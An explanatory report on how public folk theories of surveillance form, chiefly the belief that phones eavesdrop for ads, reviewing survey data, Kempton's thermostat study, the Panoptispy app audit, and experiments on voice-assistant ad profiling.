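# How public folk theories about AI surveillance form and whether they match reality

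## What is a folk theory of surveillance?

Many people believe that their phones listen to their conversations to choose which ads to show them. The belief tends to arise when two people talk about a product and an ad for it soon appears on one of their phones or tablets. Companies deny using microphones this way, and other explanations for the match exist, but plenty of people find those less convincing than their own. People hold similar theories about facial recognition, governments' scoring of citizens, and what chatbots know about their users. Researchers call such beliefs folk theories, and study them partly because people act on them whether or not they are right.

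Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025), in *My phone must be listening!*, surveyed 886 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Poland about seeing ads for things they had talked about. They call these ads "conversation-related", which leaves the cause open. To avoid suggesting an explanation, they introduced the topic in their questionnaire with the words "coincidental or not" and left out the word "surveillance". Some of the respondents who suspected the microphone said that it happened too often to be chance, that the product was too obscure, that the ad arrived two minutes after the conversation, or that they had never searched for the product. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023), a study of citizens' comments on the software that recommends content online, includes the comment "like my phone is secretly listening".

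These reasons are sensible. Each rules out a rival explanation, or seems to, and someone who cannot see inside an ad system has little other evidence.

### Folk theories, mental models and surveillance beliefs

A folk theory is an informal explanation that ordinary people use to make sense of how a system works. Segijn and colleagues take their account of folk theories from *Concepts and Folk Theories*, a 2011 review by Susan Gelman and Cristine Legare. On that account, a folk theory is a partly intuitive idea that helps people understand everyday events. It may be pure speculation, and it can feel solid because everyone in a group accepts it, even if nobody has checked it systematically. Some folk theories still turn out to be correct.

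A mental model is narrower than a folk theory. It is a person's internal picture of a system's parts and workings, which lets that person predict what the system will do. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) compare a mental model to a functional blueprint, and treat folk theories as looser and broader, closer to guiding beliefs about a whole system. A mental model of a listening phone would include a microphone that stays on, something that picks product names out of conversation, and a way to get those names to an advertiser. Many people who suspect their phones of listening have nothing this detailed in mind. In all three countries that Segijn and colleagues surveyed, some respondents attributed the ads to "artificial intelligence" or "algorithms" without explaining further.

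A surveillance belief is a belief about the extent and aim of surveillance. "My phone records everything I say" is about extent, and "so that companies can sell me things" is about aim. Two people can agree that a phone picks up speech but disagree about the aim, with one thinking the company wants to improve its speech recognition and the other thinking it wants to sell ads.

### Kempton's thermostat study

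A folk theory that gets the mechanism wrong may be more than a mistake to correct. The classic reason for thinking so comes from home heating. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about what happens when they turn up a thermostat, and found two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, and a higher setting makes the furnace put out more heat per minute. Engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct. The valve theory is wrong because the furnace runs at a single speed, and a higher setting only makes it run for longer.

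The clearest example of a valve theorist in Kempton's study was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, who compared the thermostat dial to a car's gas pedal. If he felt cold, he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of warm air quickly, then turn it down again. Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats, but he had a complete theory of how they worked and rules for using one.

The valve theory leads to a surprising amount of good advice. It implies that people should turn up the heat when the weather gets colder, which is right in many houses because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold. It also implies that someone who comes in from the snow should set the dial above the usual mark for a while. This works because cold walls and clothes keep a person chilly after the air has reached the right temperature. Most importantly, the theory correctly predicts that a lower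 setting burns less fuel, although valve theorists have the wrong reason in mind. The actual reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls and roof. One informant's husband, by contrast, reasoned from the correct theory to a false conclusion. He thought turning the heat down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to burn the saved fuel in the morning to reheat the house.

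The main drawback of the valve theory is the effort of adjusting the thermostat. Princeton researchers had logged the thermostat settings of 26 New Jersey houses, and in one, someone apparently adjusted the dial at least once an hour whenever anyone was awake.

Kempton's evidence is thin in places. Of the 12 people in the focused interviews, two gave the full valve theory and at least three gave part of it. From these and two other small studies, Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held at least some of the theory. Nobody interviewed the families in the New Jersey houses, and Kempton conceded that a household may keep adjusting the thermostat because its members disagree about the temperature. A later British study, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, matched some people's ideas to the feedback theory but found the other categories ambiguous.

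Kempton probably also gives the valve theory too much credit. Someone who holds the feedback theory can still set the dial high for half an hour when cold, and a valve theorist could make the husband's mistake just as easily. But a theory can be wrong about the mechanism and still lead people to do sensible things. Kempton therefore worried that if everyone switched to the feedback theory, some people might lose their reason for turning down the heat at night, and the country could end up burning more fuel. Similarly, someone who learns that their phone was not listening might wrongly conclude that nobody was collecting any data about them.

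### From thermostats to computers and social media

Researchers later applied the same kind of analysis to computer security. *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) describes eight folk models held by home computer users, four of viruses and other malicious software and four of hackers. People used these models to decide which expert advice to follow and to justify ignoring some of it. Kauer, Günther and colleagues (2012) repeated the study in Germany for *A Comparison of American and German Folk Models of Home Computer Security* and sorted the answers into eleven models. Eight of these were similar to Wash's, so the ideas are not limited to Americans.

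A mistaken folk theory can be harder to notice in computer security than in home heating. Someone who misunderstands a thermostat at least feels the cold, but someone who misunderstands hackers may never notice that their computer has become part of a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that attackers use against third parties, because the damage falls on other people. Wash argues that botnets are hard to eliminate because they exploit gaps in folk models, and many owners see no need to take protective steps.

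Research on social media feeds showed that people may also have no theory at all. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 62.5% did not know that an algorithm chose which posts they saw. These users thought the feed showed every post from their friends. When they missed one, they supposed that they had scrolled too fast or that a friend had decided to leave them out, so the hidden algorithm affected how people judged their friendships. Eslami and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people did have a theory and acted on it. Some teenagers put brand names in their posts because they believed Facebook ranked such posts higher. Other users blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, when the pictures filled the feed because they were popular.

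Once people know about the algorithm, they come up with many explanations for it. *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, which also drew on interviews with 40 Facebook users, recorded ten folk theories of how the feed works.

To find out where such theories come from, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 at and around an American university and had them arrange cards to show how they thought a feed selected posts. Nearly all (89%) drew on what they had noticed on the platform, and half combined this with things they had heard from friends or read in the media. The researchers rated 60.7% of the theories as malleable and 28.6% as rigid. People with rigid theories tended to rely on their own observations and take little from anyone else. Because the participants were few and all young, the exact shares matter less than the presence of both kinds of theory.

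DeVito and colleagues argue that people wanted a theory to be useful, and that a "good enough" theory would do. One student from India wanted friends back home to see photos of life in America, and came to believe that hashtags decided who saw a post on Instagram. The student started adding them, and the posts got more attention from the right people. The student could try the theory out and see a result, whether or not the theory was right about how Instagram's software works.

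A person who suspects their phone of listening has much less evidence for testing that suspicion. They can see the ads but not the data behind them, and if the ads stop, nobody can tell them why. Surveillance is more like the botnet than the thermostat in this way, because a wrong theory can last for years without anything in daily life to correct it.

### What "my phone is listening" can mean

Part of the trouble in judging the belief is that the same sentence covers at least five different claims.

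1. The phone is waiting for a wake word. Voice assistants such as Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant process sound continuously so that they can catch the phrase that starts a command.
2. The phone sometimes records by mistake. If the assistant takes other speech for its wake word, it starts recording when nobody asked it to. This is a false activation.
3. An app picks up sounds other than conversation, for instance to recognise a song or a television programme playing in the room.
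4. Apps continuously record conversation and use what people say to target ads.
5. A government or a criminal has bugged the phone.

The eavesdropping belief, in the strict sense, is that companies record people continuously to target ads, and this is the claim that companies deny. Other claims about listening need their own evidence. No one disputes that assistants listen for wake words. Spyware that can use a microphone also exists. *SPEAKE(a)R* (2016), a paper on turning loudspeakers into microphones, cites many types that researchers had already found in circulation. Segijn and colleagues note that a European Parliament committee of inquiry took up the Polish government's alleged use of surveillance software. But a state bugging a politician's phone to learn that person's secrets doesn't show that advertisers record millions of ordinary households to sell them products.

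Even researchers conflate these claims. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025), a literature review, reports growing evidence that smart devices secretly record private conversations. In support, it cites wake-word detection, the risk of unintended recordings, and the possibility that hackers or companies might exploit always-on microphones. These are reasonable concerns, but none is a case of a company recording conversations to choose ads, so a reader may think the eavesdropping belief has more support than it does.

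Technical feasibility is also weak evidence for the belief that phones eavesdrop. Segijn and colleagues accept that a phone could eavesdrop for advertisers, and that companies have used microphones to collect voice data to improve their services. Both facts make the belief less far-fetched. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* makes the related point that after so many privacy scandals, it is hard to assure worried people that their worry is mere paranoia. That seems right about trust, since a company that has misled people deserves more suspicion. But suspicion is only a reason to investigate, for example by inspecting what an app sends over the network.

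Evidence against one surveillance claim also does not rule out others. If a search found no app that records conversations for ads, voice assistants could still record by accident, and a particular journalist's phone could still have spyware.

People's own wording is sometimes more precise about these distinctions than the slogan is. Some Dutch respondents wrote *luisteren* (to listen) or *meeluisteren* (to listen along), while others wrote *afluisteren* (to eavesdrop). Polish respondents split similarly between a verb for recording and a verb for eavesdropping. Segijn and colleagues think the choice of word may reflect how serious people think the matter is.

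### Three measures of a theory

Asking whether a folk theory of surveillance is "true" mixes up three questions, which can have different answers.

The first question is whether the theory correctly describes how information gets from a person to whoever uses it. The second is whether it is roughly right about how much data companies or governments collect, and about how many people. A theory can err by assuming too much or too little, and the Facebook users who did not know that anything was choosing their posts assumed too little. The last question, which comes from Kempton, is whether the theory leads people to do things that serve their own goals, with drawbacks they would accept if they understood the system.

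Suppose someone talks about a tent with a friend and sees an ad for it that evening because of retargeting, which means showing people ads based on sites they visited or products they viewed earlier. If they think a microphone picked up the conversation, they are wrong about the mechanism but may still have a fair idea of how much companies record about people. Someone who dismisses the ad as coincidence is right that nobody recorded the conversation, but may badly underestimate how much a retailer knows about their past browsing.

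Whether a precaution helps depends on what a person wants to prevent. Blocking an app's access to the microphone will not stop an ad that comes from browsing history. Lowering one's voice around the phone will not stop it either, and does harm if people start to avoid subjects they would otherwise discuss freely. Switching off the voice assistant is useless against the tent ad, but it does protect against false activations, which is a good reason to do it for somebody who mainly dislikes the thought of strangers hearing a recording from the kitchen.

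## How many people think their phones listen, and who are they?

In a 2023 survey, most Americans, Dutch people and Poles rated phones listening in as a likely explanation for ads related to conversations. Far fewer mentioned listening when they had to explain such an ad in their own words, so estimates of how many people hold this belief depend a great deal on how pollsters ask about it.

### The survey in three countries

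The figures come from an online survey that Segijn and colleagues ran that spring. Survey companies recruited adults who used a smartphone every day, 300 in the United States and 293 in each of the other two countries, with quotas based on national demographics. Respondents said whether they had ever received an ad for something they had recently talked about, and then wrote how they thought this worked, imagining the experience if they had never had it. On the next page, they all rated how likely several ready-made explanations were.

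| | United States | Netherlands | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had noticed a conversation-related ad | 78% | 67% | 53% |
| Rated eavesdropping a somewhat to very likely cause | 72% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Named eavesdropping in their own words (only those who had noticed such an ad) | 47.2% | 20.2% | 27.6% |

Some people suspect eavesdropping without having noticed a matching ad. In Poland, more people rated eavesdropping likely than were sure they had seen such an ad. Of the 33 Americans who had not seen one and gave a usable answer, 12 still named eavesdropping as the explanation when they imagined seeing one. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that the explanation is familiar enough for people to give it without having seen such an ad.

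The open question probably undercounts believers. Many people described talking about something and then seeing an ad for it, but gave no cause. Most of these answers hinted at eavesdropping, but the coders only counted answers that mentioned it explicitly. Answers without a cause made up 20% of answers among Americans who had noticed an ad, 36% among the Dutch and 42% among Poles. Counting them all as belief in eavesdropping would raise the shares in the last row to about 67%, 57% and 69%. The true shares lie somewhere between those in the last row and these higher figures, because the same category included people who wrote that they did *not* believe devices were listening.

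### What the wording of a question does

People who see a list of explanations are reminded of possibilities they might not have thought of, and they can easily rate several as likely. The clearest example in the survey is priming, the idea that a conversation makes a person more likely to notice an ad they would have received anyway. Only about 2% of the Americans and Dutch people who had noticed a matching ad suggested this themselves, and none of the Poles did. But when Americans saw it on the list, they rated it the most likely explanation on average, at 5.04 compared with 4.69 for eavesdropping (higher means more likely). The Dutch also rated it above eavesdropping, while the Poles rated it slightly below.

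In all three countries, respondents also rated data traces, such as earlier searches and online shopping, higher on average than eavesdropping. Many of the people who suspect their phones of listening evidently know about online tracking too. A company could in principle record both searches and speech, so someone who ticks "likely" for eavesdropping may be adding it to the tracking they already believe happens. Among Americans who had noticed a matching ad, though, eavesdropping was rated slightly higher than data traces.

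In a 2021 British survey by the polling company YouGov, 61% of smartphone owners thought it fairly or very likely that their phone was listening when nobody had asked it to (*Three in five smartphone owners say it’s likely...*). Two thirds of Britons had noticed an ad for a product they had talked about in person. But only 22% of Britons attributed such ads to a listening device, while 39% attributed them to their browsing history or other personal data.

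These answers are compatible because the first question was about whether a phone listens, and the second was about what causes a particular kind of ad. A person could think that a voice assistant picks up more than it should and still attribute the ad to last week's shopping. The 22% is the better figure for the eavesdropping belief in the strict sense, which includes the link to advertising. It may be a little low, because someone who suspects both causes but has to pick the main one may well pick browsing.

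Suspicion also varied by device. Seven in ten owners of smart home devices thought these were probably listening, but only 35% of laptop owners thought the same of their laptops. Laptops usually have microphones too, so the presence of a microphone doesn't fully explain people's suspicion.

### Other polls, and some to distrust

Jones (2022), in *Is my mobile phone listening to me?*, cites a 2019 Consumer Reports survey of 1,006 American adults in which nearly half of smartphone owners believed that their phone was recording their conversations. The 72% from 2023 is higher, but the difference does not establish that the belief has spread, because the questions were worded differently. "I believe my phone does this" is a stronger statement than "this is a somewhat likely reason for an ad", which could account for much of the gap.

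Two more recent YouGov surveys asked Americans about targeted ads and data collection. Marketing Dive (2025) reported that 54% felt creeped out by ads based on their online behaviour, and that Americans were the least comfortable with such ads among the 17 markets studied. *Technology Usage* (2026), a May 2026 survey of 2,211 adult citizens, found that 52% of those asked said they often or sometimes encountered "invasive data collection" online. Another 18% were not sure, the highest "not sure" share for any of the 12 online problems listed. These figures don't measure how many people think their phones are listening.

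The higher and more recent figures are weak evidence. Y100 FM's *70% of Americans think their phone is listening to their conversations* (2026), on the website of a Texas radio station, repeats a number from the advertising company Vibe. That number is close to the American figure in the 2023 survey, but the similarity does not confirm either one. Vibe has a commercial reason to publish on a popular worry about ads, and a percentage is of little use without the exact question and a description of who answered it.

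Android Authority's *You overwhelmingly think your phone is listening to you for ads* (2023) reports a poll of the technology website's readers in which 75% of voters said they believed this. The poll is more obviously flawed because people who already suspect their phones are more likely to open an article on the subject and vote, and more votes would not fix that.

In India, a survey by the company LocalCircles found that 67% of respondents had noticed ads for things they had only discussed aloud, up from 53% four years earlier. The increase could be real, or the later survey could have reached different people. The survey measured whether people noticed such ads, not what caused them, but The Hans India's headline, *Privacy Fears Rise as Two in Three Indians Report Ads Triggered by Private Conversations*, treats the figure as a report of the cause.

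### Who suspects their phone?

Young Britons are much more likely than older ones to suspect that their devices listen to them. In the 2021 poll, 34% of people aged 18 to 24 blamed listening for ads that matched their conversations, and 34% blamed personal data. Among those aged 55 and over, the shares were 9% and 48%. Young people were also more likely to have noticed such ads (74% against 54%), but that difference is too small to explain the gap in suspicion. In the American survey that Marketing Dive reported, however, discomfort with personalised ads rose with age. The two surveys cover different countries and years, so the comparison is loose, but disliking targeted ads and suspecting that phones listen seem to be separate attitudes.

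Segijn and colleagues tested several other characteristics and found the same main results in all three countries. People who had noticed an ad related to one of their conversations rated eavesdropping as more likely than people who had not. Among those who had noticed one, ratings were higher the more often it had happened and the sooner they remembered the ad appearing after the conversation. Ratings also rose with how often people had heard of it happening to someone else. In the United States this correlation was .34 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), about the same as the .32 for people's own experiences.

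The strongest correlate in the United States and the Netherlands was conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to believe in conspiracy theories. Its correlation with the eavesdropping belief was .38 in the United States, .37 in the Netherlands and .28 in Poland. Even the highest of these accounts for only about 14% of the variation in people's ratings, and a belief that most of a sample calls likely must be shared by many ordinary people, so it would be wrong to picture the typical believer as a conspiracy theorist.

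The scale may also exaggerate the connection. Respondents scored higher if they agreed that organisations "closely monitor all citizens" and that organisations usually hide the true motives for their decisions. The first statement is nearly a surveillance belief itself, so some correlation with the belief that phones listen is almost guaranteed. Someone could also agree with both statements after reading about real privacy scandals.

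Segijn and colleagues expected tech-savvy people to be less likely to believe in eavesdropping, but found no significant relation in any country. They had people rate their own tech-savviness, with statements such as "Using any technological device comes easy to me", so someone could score high without knowing how companies sell ads.

The researchers had also planned to measure people's awareness of algorithms with true-or-false statements, for instance that a website can collect information about visitors who never register. They dropped the measure because a correct answer could come from either real understanding or a general suspicion that everything is tracked. The same problem affects any quiz meant to separate informed people from folk theorists.

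The country differences are harder to interpret. Segijn and colleagues suggest that Europeans may be less inclined to believe in eavesdropping because they assume EU data protection law forbids it. That is plausible, but a different company recruited the respondents in each country, and the Americans also rated themselves more tech-savvy than the Europeans did. Some of the gap may come from who signs up for each company's surveys.

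Suspicion that devices listen is also linked to how much people trust them. In *The perceived surveillance of conversations through smart devices*, Frick, Wilms and colleagues (2021) surveyed 277 people online and found that trust in smart devices, computer anxiety and earlier negative experiences predicted worry that devices record conversations for ads. In *More Than Just Data*, Abu Dayeh, Al Attiyah and colleagues found that people who distrusted voice assistants were more likely to believe in audio-based ad targeting. Of their 35 participants, 22 (63%) thought companies used such targeting, but the sample is so small that this is a poor estimate of how common the belief is among the public.

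### Which comes first?

Segijn and colleagues questioned each person only once, so their results can't show whether seeing uncanny ads, and hearing that others have seen them, leads people to believe their phones are listening. The belief could equally come first. Someone who already suspects their phone may watch for ads that match their conversations, count an ad as a match when another person would scroll past it, and remember the ad appearing sooner after the conversation than it did. Each ad they noticed this way would then strengthen their suspicion.

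Heavy social media use could also produce the pattern without either one causing the other. People who spend hours a day on social media see more ads, which gives them more chances of a match, and more posts about listening phones. The direction of cause is also unclear for trust, because a person who thinks a voice assistant is spying on them has a reason to stop trusting it. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or record which ads they received and compare these with what they remember.

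### What advertising professionals think

*Advertising Professionals’ Views on Advertising Seemingly Related to Offline Conversations* (2026) surveyed 74 people who work in advertising and found no consensus on whether targeting based on offline conversations happens. According to the Advertising Research Foundation's summary, *Are Devices Really Listening?* (2026), most thought such targeting was technically possible. Many attributed people's experiences to other causes, such as targeting based on earlier online activity, predictions of what people will want, trending topics, or confirmation bias.

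People who work in advertising disagree about this, but their jobs do not necessarily make them experts on it. Someone who buys ads for a shoe company sees the options that platforms offer to buyers and may have no idea what an app's code does. Still, if people inside the industry cannot say with confidence what it does, an outsider's uncertainty is hardly a sign of ignorance.

In the online discussions that Jones studied, one media buyer offered a better argument than a general opinion about whether phone listening is feasible. The buyer, who had bought ads for very large brands, wrote that no company, not even Facebook, had ever offered them voice data, although they would have bought it. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but if phones did listen for advertisers, someone would have to sell the data, and investigators could look for that product.

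### How the belief travels

Segijn took up the subject because students and colleagues kept describing conversations near a phone and the eerily similar ads that followed, according to the University of Minnesota's *The Silent Eavesdropper*. Most people now seem to come across such stories online. *Conversation-Related Advertising and Electronic Eavesdropping* (2024), an earlier paper from the three-country survey, reports that social media is a main way people hear about these ads. It is also where they most often see them, so the ad and the explanation for it can appear in the same feed.

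To study how these stories are structured, Jones collected 1,293 comments from Reddit, 84 answers from Quora and 8,555 comments on five popular YouTube videos. Believers outnumbered sceptics by more than two to one, but people who comment on videos about listening phones don't represent the public. The believers' stories were very similar. The teller says something odd happened, describes a conversation and then an ad, insists they never searched for the product, and ends with a word like "creepy" or the question "Coincidence?". In one story, a couple making fried chicken discussed buying a fry basket, and the next day Facebook showed one of them an ad for a deep fry kit.

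Jones argues that these stories are persuasive largely because of the order of events. When a conversation comes first and an ad second, readers tend to infer that one caused the other, even if the teller doesn't say so. Other people then reply that the same thing happened to them and add their own stories. After enough replies, people treat the number of stories as evidence. One commenter admitted that nobody could work out how it was done, but thought too many people had experienced it for it to be imaginary.

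Sceptics can make the stories harder to dismiss, because later storytellers answer their objections in advance. Sceptics point out that the person may have forgotten a search, or that someone else in the house may have looked the product up. One commenter accepted that a shared internet address might explain some cases, then described others that it didn't seem to explain.

The belief also spreads through home experiments. One person repeated phrases about going back to university twice a day for five days, and reported ads for courses. Another, who had a full head of hair, talked a lot about hair implants and then saw ads for them. Such tests have become a small genre on YouTube, and Jones compares them to the Ice Bucket Challenge because anyone can join in. They look more scientific than an anecdote, but one sceptic asked how often the same ads appear when nobody has mentioned the product.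 People are also more likely to see tests that seem to work, because someone who talks about hair implants for a week and gets no ads has little reason to post a video about it.

Some stories start from a real recording. *Convenience vs. Control* (2026), a study of young people who use voice assistants, describes participants who saw related ads after speaking to their assistant and took this as evidence that platforms were sharing their conversations. These participants had deliberately spoken to a device that processes speech, which is very different from a phone overhearing a dinner conversation, though the two cases sound the same when retold in a sentence or two.

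News coverage adds some authority to the belief, though Segijn and colleagues note that few people hear about the phenomenon that way. The Independent's report on YouGov's British results, *Most smartphone users think their device is listening to their conversations* (Petter, 2021), based its headline on the 61%. The newspaper could just as accurately have used the other question, which found that only about one in five Britons blame a listening device for matching ads.

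## Have audits caught apps recording conversations for ads?

No published audit has caught an app secretly recording conversations to choose ads. The largest audit tested thousands of Android apps and found several that recorded the screen or uploaded photos without disclosing it, but none that sent audio. It would probably have missed an app that converted speech to text before sending it, which phones can now do easily. Finding no audio in network traffic is therefore weaker evidence against eavesdropping than it once seemed, and other evidence is needed too.

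### The Panoptispy audit

*Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018) looked for apps that send photos, video or sound over the internet in ways their users would not expect. The researchers collected 17,260 Android apps, 15,627 from Google Play and the rest from three Chinese app stores.

The researchers began with static analysis, examining each app without running it. Every Android app includes a file that lists the permissions it may ask for, and 43.8% of these apps listed the microphone. The researchers also searched each app's code for commands that record sound, take pictures or capture the screen. Where possible, they worked out whether a command came from the app's developer or from a library, a ready-made package of code by another company. A library shares the permissions of the app that contains it, so someone who lets a game use the microphone also lets the game's advertising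 library use it. Even the game's developer may not know what that library does.

An app can contain a recording command that never runs, so the researchers next watched apps in use. They ran 9,100 apps on ten real phones, choosing mostly apps that asked for the camera or microphone. A program tapped and swiped at random in each app for up to 16 minutes. Before each test, the researchers wiped the phone and loaded a few decoy files, including a short audio clip, to catch apps that took stored media. The phone's traffic passed through a proxy that decrypted it and kept a copy.

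Finally, the researchers searched the copied traffic for media files. Most types of media file begin with a known sequence of bytes, so software can spot a photo or a sound recording inside other data. To test this method, the researchers wrote an app that uploaded files of every type they were looking for. They recovered every type except raw audio, which has no known opening sequence. They thought apps were unlikely to send raw audio because the files are so large.

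Panoptispy, a 2018 study of Android apps, found no app that sent out an audio recording. It found 21 cases of apps sending images or video, and counted 12 of these as leaks, either because users would not expect the upload or because the files were sent unencrypted. The delivery app GoPuff began recording its own screen as soon as someone opened it, and sent the video, which could include the user's ZIP code, to the analytics company Appsee. A networking app for two conferences sent 45 screenshots to a software-testing company, including one that showed a message to another user. Several photo-editing apps uploaded pictures that people probably assumed stayed on the phone.

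Android required no permission for this kind of screen recording, so a user who refused every request would still have been exposed to it. GoPuff removed Appsee's code after the researchers got in touch. Finding the screen recording also makes the audio result more convincing, because it shows that the method could catch a company recording people without telling them.

### What the audit could have missed

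News headlines treated the study as a refutation of the eavesdropping belief, but it couldn't support that conclusion. Random tapping can't log in to an account, so the tests missed whatever an app does only after login. That is a serious gap for social media apps, which do very little until someone logs in. The researchers also left out what apps do in the background, although people who suspect their phones often describe a conversation that took place while the phone lay on a table. The procedure they describe doesn't include anyone talking near the phones, so an app that started recording only when it detected speech could have stayed idle.

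Searching for media files leaves other gaps. The search would miss a recording that an app had encrypted itself or split across several transfers. It would also miss a transcript, which is just text. Pan and colleagues found that two voice assistants, Hound and Robin, turned speech into text on the phone and uploaded only the text. Both apps exist to process speech, so they were doing nothing sinister, but a covert listener could have used the same method in 2018.

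Kröger and Raschke (2019), in *Is My Phone Listening in?*, reviewed most of these limits and concluded that the approach would only uncover "highly unsophisticated eavesdropping attempts". That describes the method fairly but understates how useful the result is. An audit that catches only careless or unashamed companies can still catch a lot, because companies that record people often make little effort to hide it. Appsee, for example, advertised on its website that clients could watch every user action.

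The apps in the study date from 2017 or earlier, and no published audit from 2025 or 2026 has repeated the work on a comparable scale. The 2025 review *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* tested no devices. *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?* (2026) audited app traffic, but only for fertility-tracking apps. It found two cases of apps explicitly sending users' health data to advertising services. The audit excluded several of the most popular fertility apps because they did not work with the researchers' proxy.

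There is even less evidence about iPhones. *The apps that listen to you* (Tunius, 2021) examined the privacy details that Apple requires from developers. About half of the 22,812 apps in its collection had supplied them. Developers declared that nine apps collected audio data for tracking by third parties. Apple's definition of audio data includes any sound recording by the user, so this does not show that the nine apps listened through the microphone. The figures also depend on developers telling the truth, and a company that secretly recorded people would be unlikely to declare it.

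### Testing the ads instead of the traffic

Another way to look for eavesdropping is to expose a device to speech and see whether the ads change. This test can work whether the device sends a recording, a transcript or a single keyword.

The BBC's *Why phones that secretly listen to us are a myth* describes a 2019 test by the mobile security company Wandera. Researchers put a Samsung phone and an iPhone in a room and played cat and dog food ads on a loop for 30 minutes, while an identical pair of phones sat in a silent room. All four had Facebook, Instagram, Chrome, Snapchat, YouTube and Amazon open with full permissions. The researchers repeated this at the same time on three days, and no relevant pet-food ads appeared on the phones in the room where the ads had played.

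Wandera also compared how much data and battery power the phones used. Usage was similar in the two rooms, and the apps sent far less data than Siri or Google's assistant sends when in use. Wandera took this as a sign that the apps were not constantly uploading recordings. The comparison is weak evidence about whether they were sending transcripts, which need much less data. Most of the Android apps used more data in the silent room, and Wandera could not explain why. With so few phones, ordinary variation in app activity could easily hide a small effect.

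Wandera's three-day test may also have been too short, because later experiments with voice assistants found that companies can take a week or more to update a person's advertising profile. But people often report seeing a matching ad within minutes or hours of a conversation, and the test is evidence against recordings leading to ads that quickly, at least for the apps and product in the test.

### What smart speakers do with commands

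Researchers have run much larger tests on voice assistants, but these tests concern commands that people give on purpose. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) simulated nine users with different interests, such as fashion, pets and cars, each with an Amazon account and an Echo speaker. The researchers installed up to 50 voice apps for each interest and had a computer speak commands to them. A tenth speaker, the control, had no voice apps and received no commands.

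The speakers' traffic was encrypted, so the researchers could see where data went but not what it contained. To test whether the commands affected advertising, they logged a web browser in to each account and visited sites that auction ad space. Advertisers tend to bid more in these auctions when they know something about the visitor. Installing the voice apps made no clear difference to the bids, but after the commands, six of the nine invented users attracted significantly higher bids than the control.

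The paper reports bids up to 30 times higher, but that figure compares the highest bids for the health and fitness user with the control's average bid. That user was one of the three whose bids did not differ significantly from the control's overall. The difference was clearest for the pets user, for whom the median bid was about five times the control's.

When Iqbal and colleagues requested the data Amazon held on the accounts, they also found that it had listed the fashion user as interested in fashion and beauty products. They concluded that Amazon was using at least the metadata of commands, such as which voice app someone had used, to infer interests for ads. Amazon's policies had not clearly disclosed this. The experiment did not test whether Amazon used conversations that the smart speakers overheard.

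A later study, *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues, 2024), separated different kinds of speech. The researchers asked Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri questions suited to an invented user, then checked which labels the company had attached to the account. The results, from 1,171 experiments over 20 months, differed sharply between companies.

| | Effect of voice commands on the user's profile | Average time for labels to appear |
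|---|---|---|
| Alexa | General questions had no effect, but shopping commands produced the expected interest every time | 7.7 days |
| Google Assistant | Some labels were right, such as "renter" in 80% of accounts, but others never appeared | 18 days |
| Siri | No labels found | Not applicable |

In the Alexa experiments, Amazon did not label a user as interested in fashion for asking Alexa factual questions about it, but did when the user told Alexa to add clothes to a shopping list. If Amazon did not build its profiles from questions people asked Alexa directly, it seems less likely to have used background conversation. But the experiments don't rule that out, because the researchers did not test background conversation, and the labels they could see may not cover everything Amazon uses to choose ads.

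Google's labels show how easily such tests can go wrong. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues created 200 Google accounts and left them unused for a week. Google still labelled 195 of them as homeowners and 92 as being in a relationship. A researcher who saw such labels after talking to a smart speaker could wrongly conclude that the talking had caused them.

Ma and Chen (2024) argue in *From Speech to Data* that Google builds profiles from the sound of people's voices. They created profiles by browsing the web, then gave Google speakers commands that revealed nothing about a person's interests, such as setting a timer. After about 50 commands, one profile's income label had changed from "moderately high" to "high", and its education label from a high school diploma to a bachelor's degree. But they used few profiles and describe no matching profile that received no commands, so the browsing could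 have caused the changes after a delay, or Google could have changed the labels without any new information. When Ma and Chen used a man's voice for a profile that Google had labelled female, the gender label stayed the same, which would be surprising if Google profiled people by voice.

Together, these studies show that what people say to a voice assistant can affect the ads they see later. Someone who tells Alexa to order dog food and later sees a dog food ad may be right that the two are connected, even though no phone was eavesdropping.

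### How much data would listening use?

The usual technical objection to the eavesdropping belief is that constant listening would need too much data and computing power. Kröger and Raschke quote one commentator who thought it might "strain even the resources of the NSA", the American electronic intelligence agency. The objection is strong against a phone that uploads everything it hears. Compressed speech can take up about 2 kilobytes per second, so a phone that recorded for 16 hours a day would upload about 115 MB daily, or 3.5 GB a month. Anyone analysing the phone's traffic should notice that much data.

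A company could learn what people were talking about from transcripts instead of full audio recordings. If a phone heard three hours of talk a day at 150 words a minute and transcribed it on the device, it would produce 27,000 words. At six characters per word, including the space, a day's transcript would take up about 160 kB.

| What the phone uploads | Per day | Per month (30 days) |
|---|---|---|
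| Sound from all 16 waking hours | 115 MB | 3.5 GB |
| Sound from the three hours of talk only | 22 MB | 650 MB |
| A transcript of those three hours | 160 kB | 5 MB |

The transcript is about 700 times smaller than the full recording and could go unnoticed in a phone's ordinary traffic. If an app sent it in 16 hourly batches, each would be about 10 kB. More than 80% of transfers in the Panoptispy tests were smaller than that, but a 10 kB batch still would not have stood out. When Pan and colleagues looked by hand for media their software might have missed, they checked only transfers of at least 100 kB. An auditor could speak unusual words near a phone and search the decrypted traffic for them, but this would fail if the app added its own encryption to the transcript.

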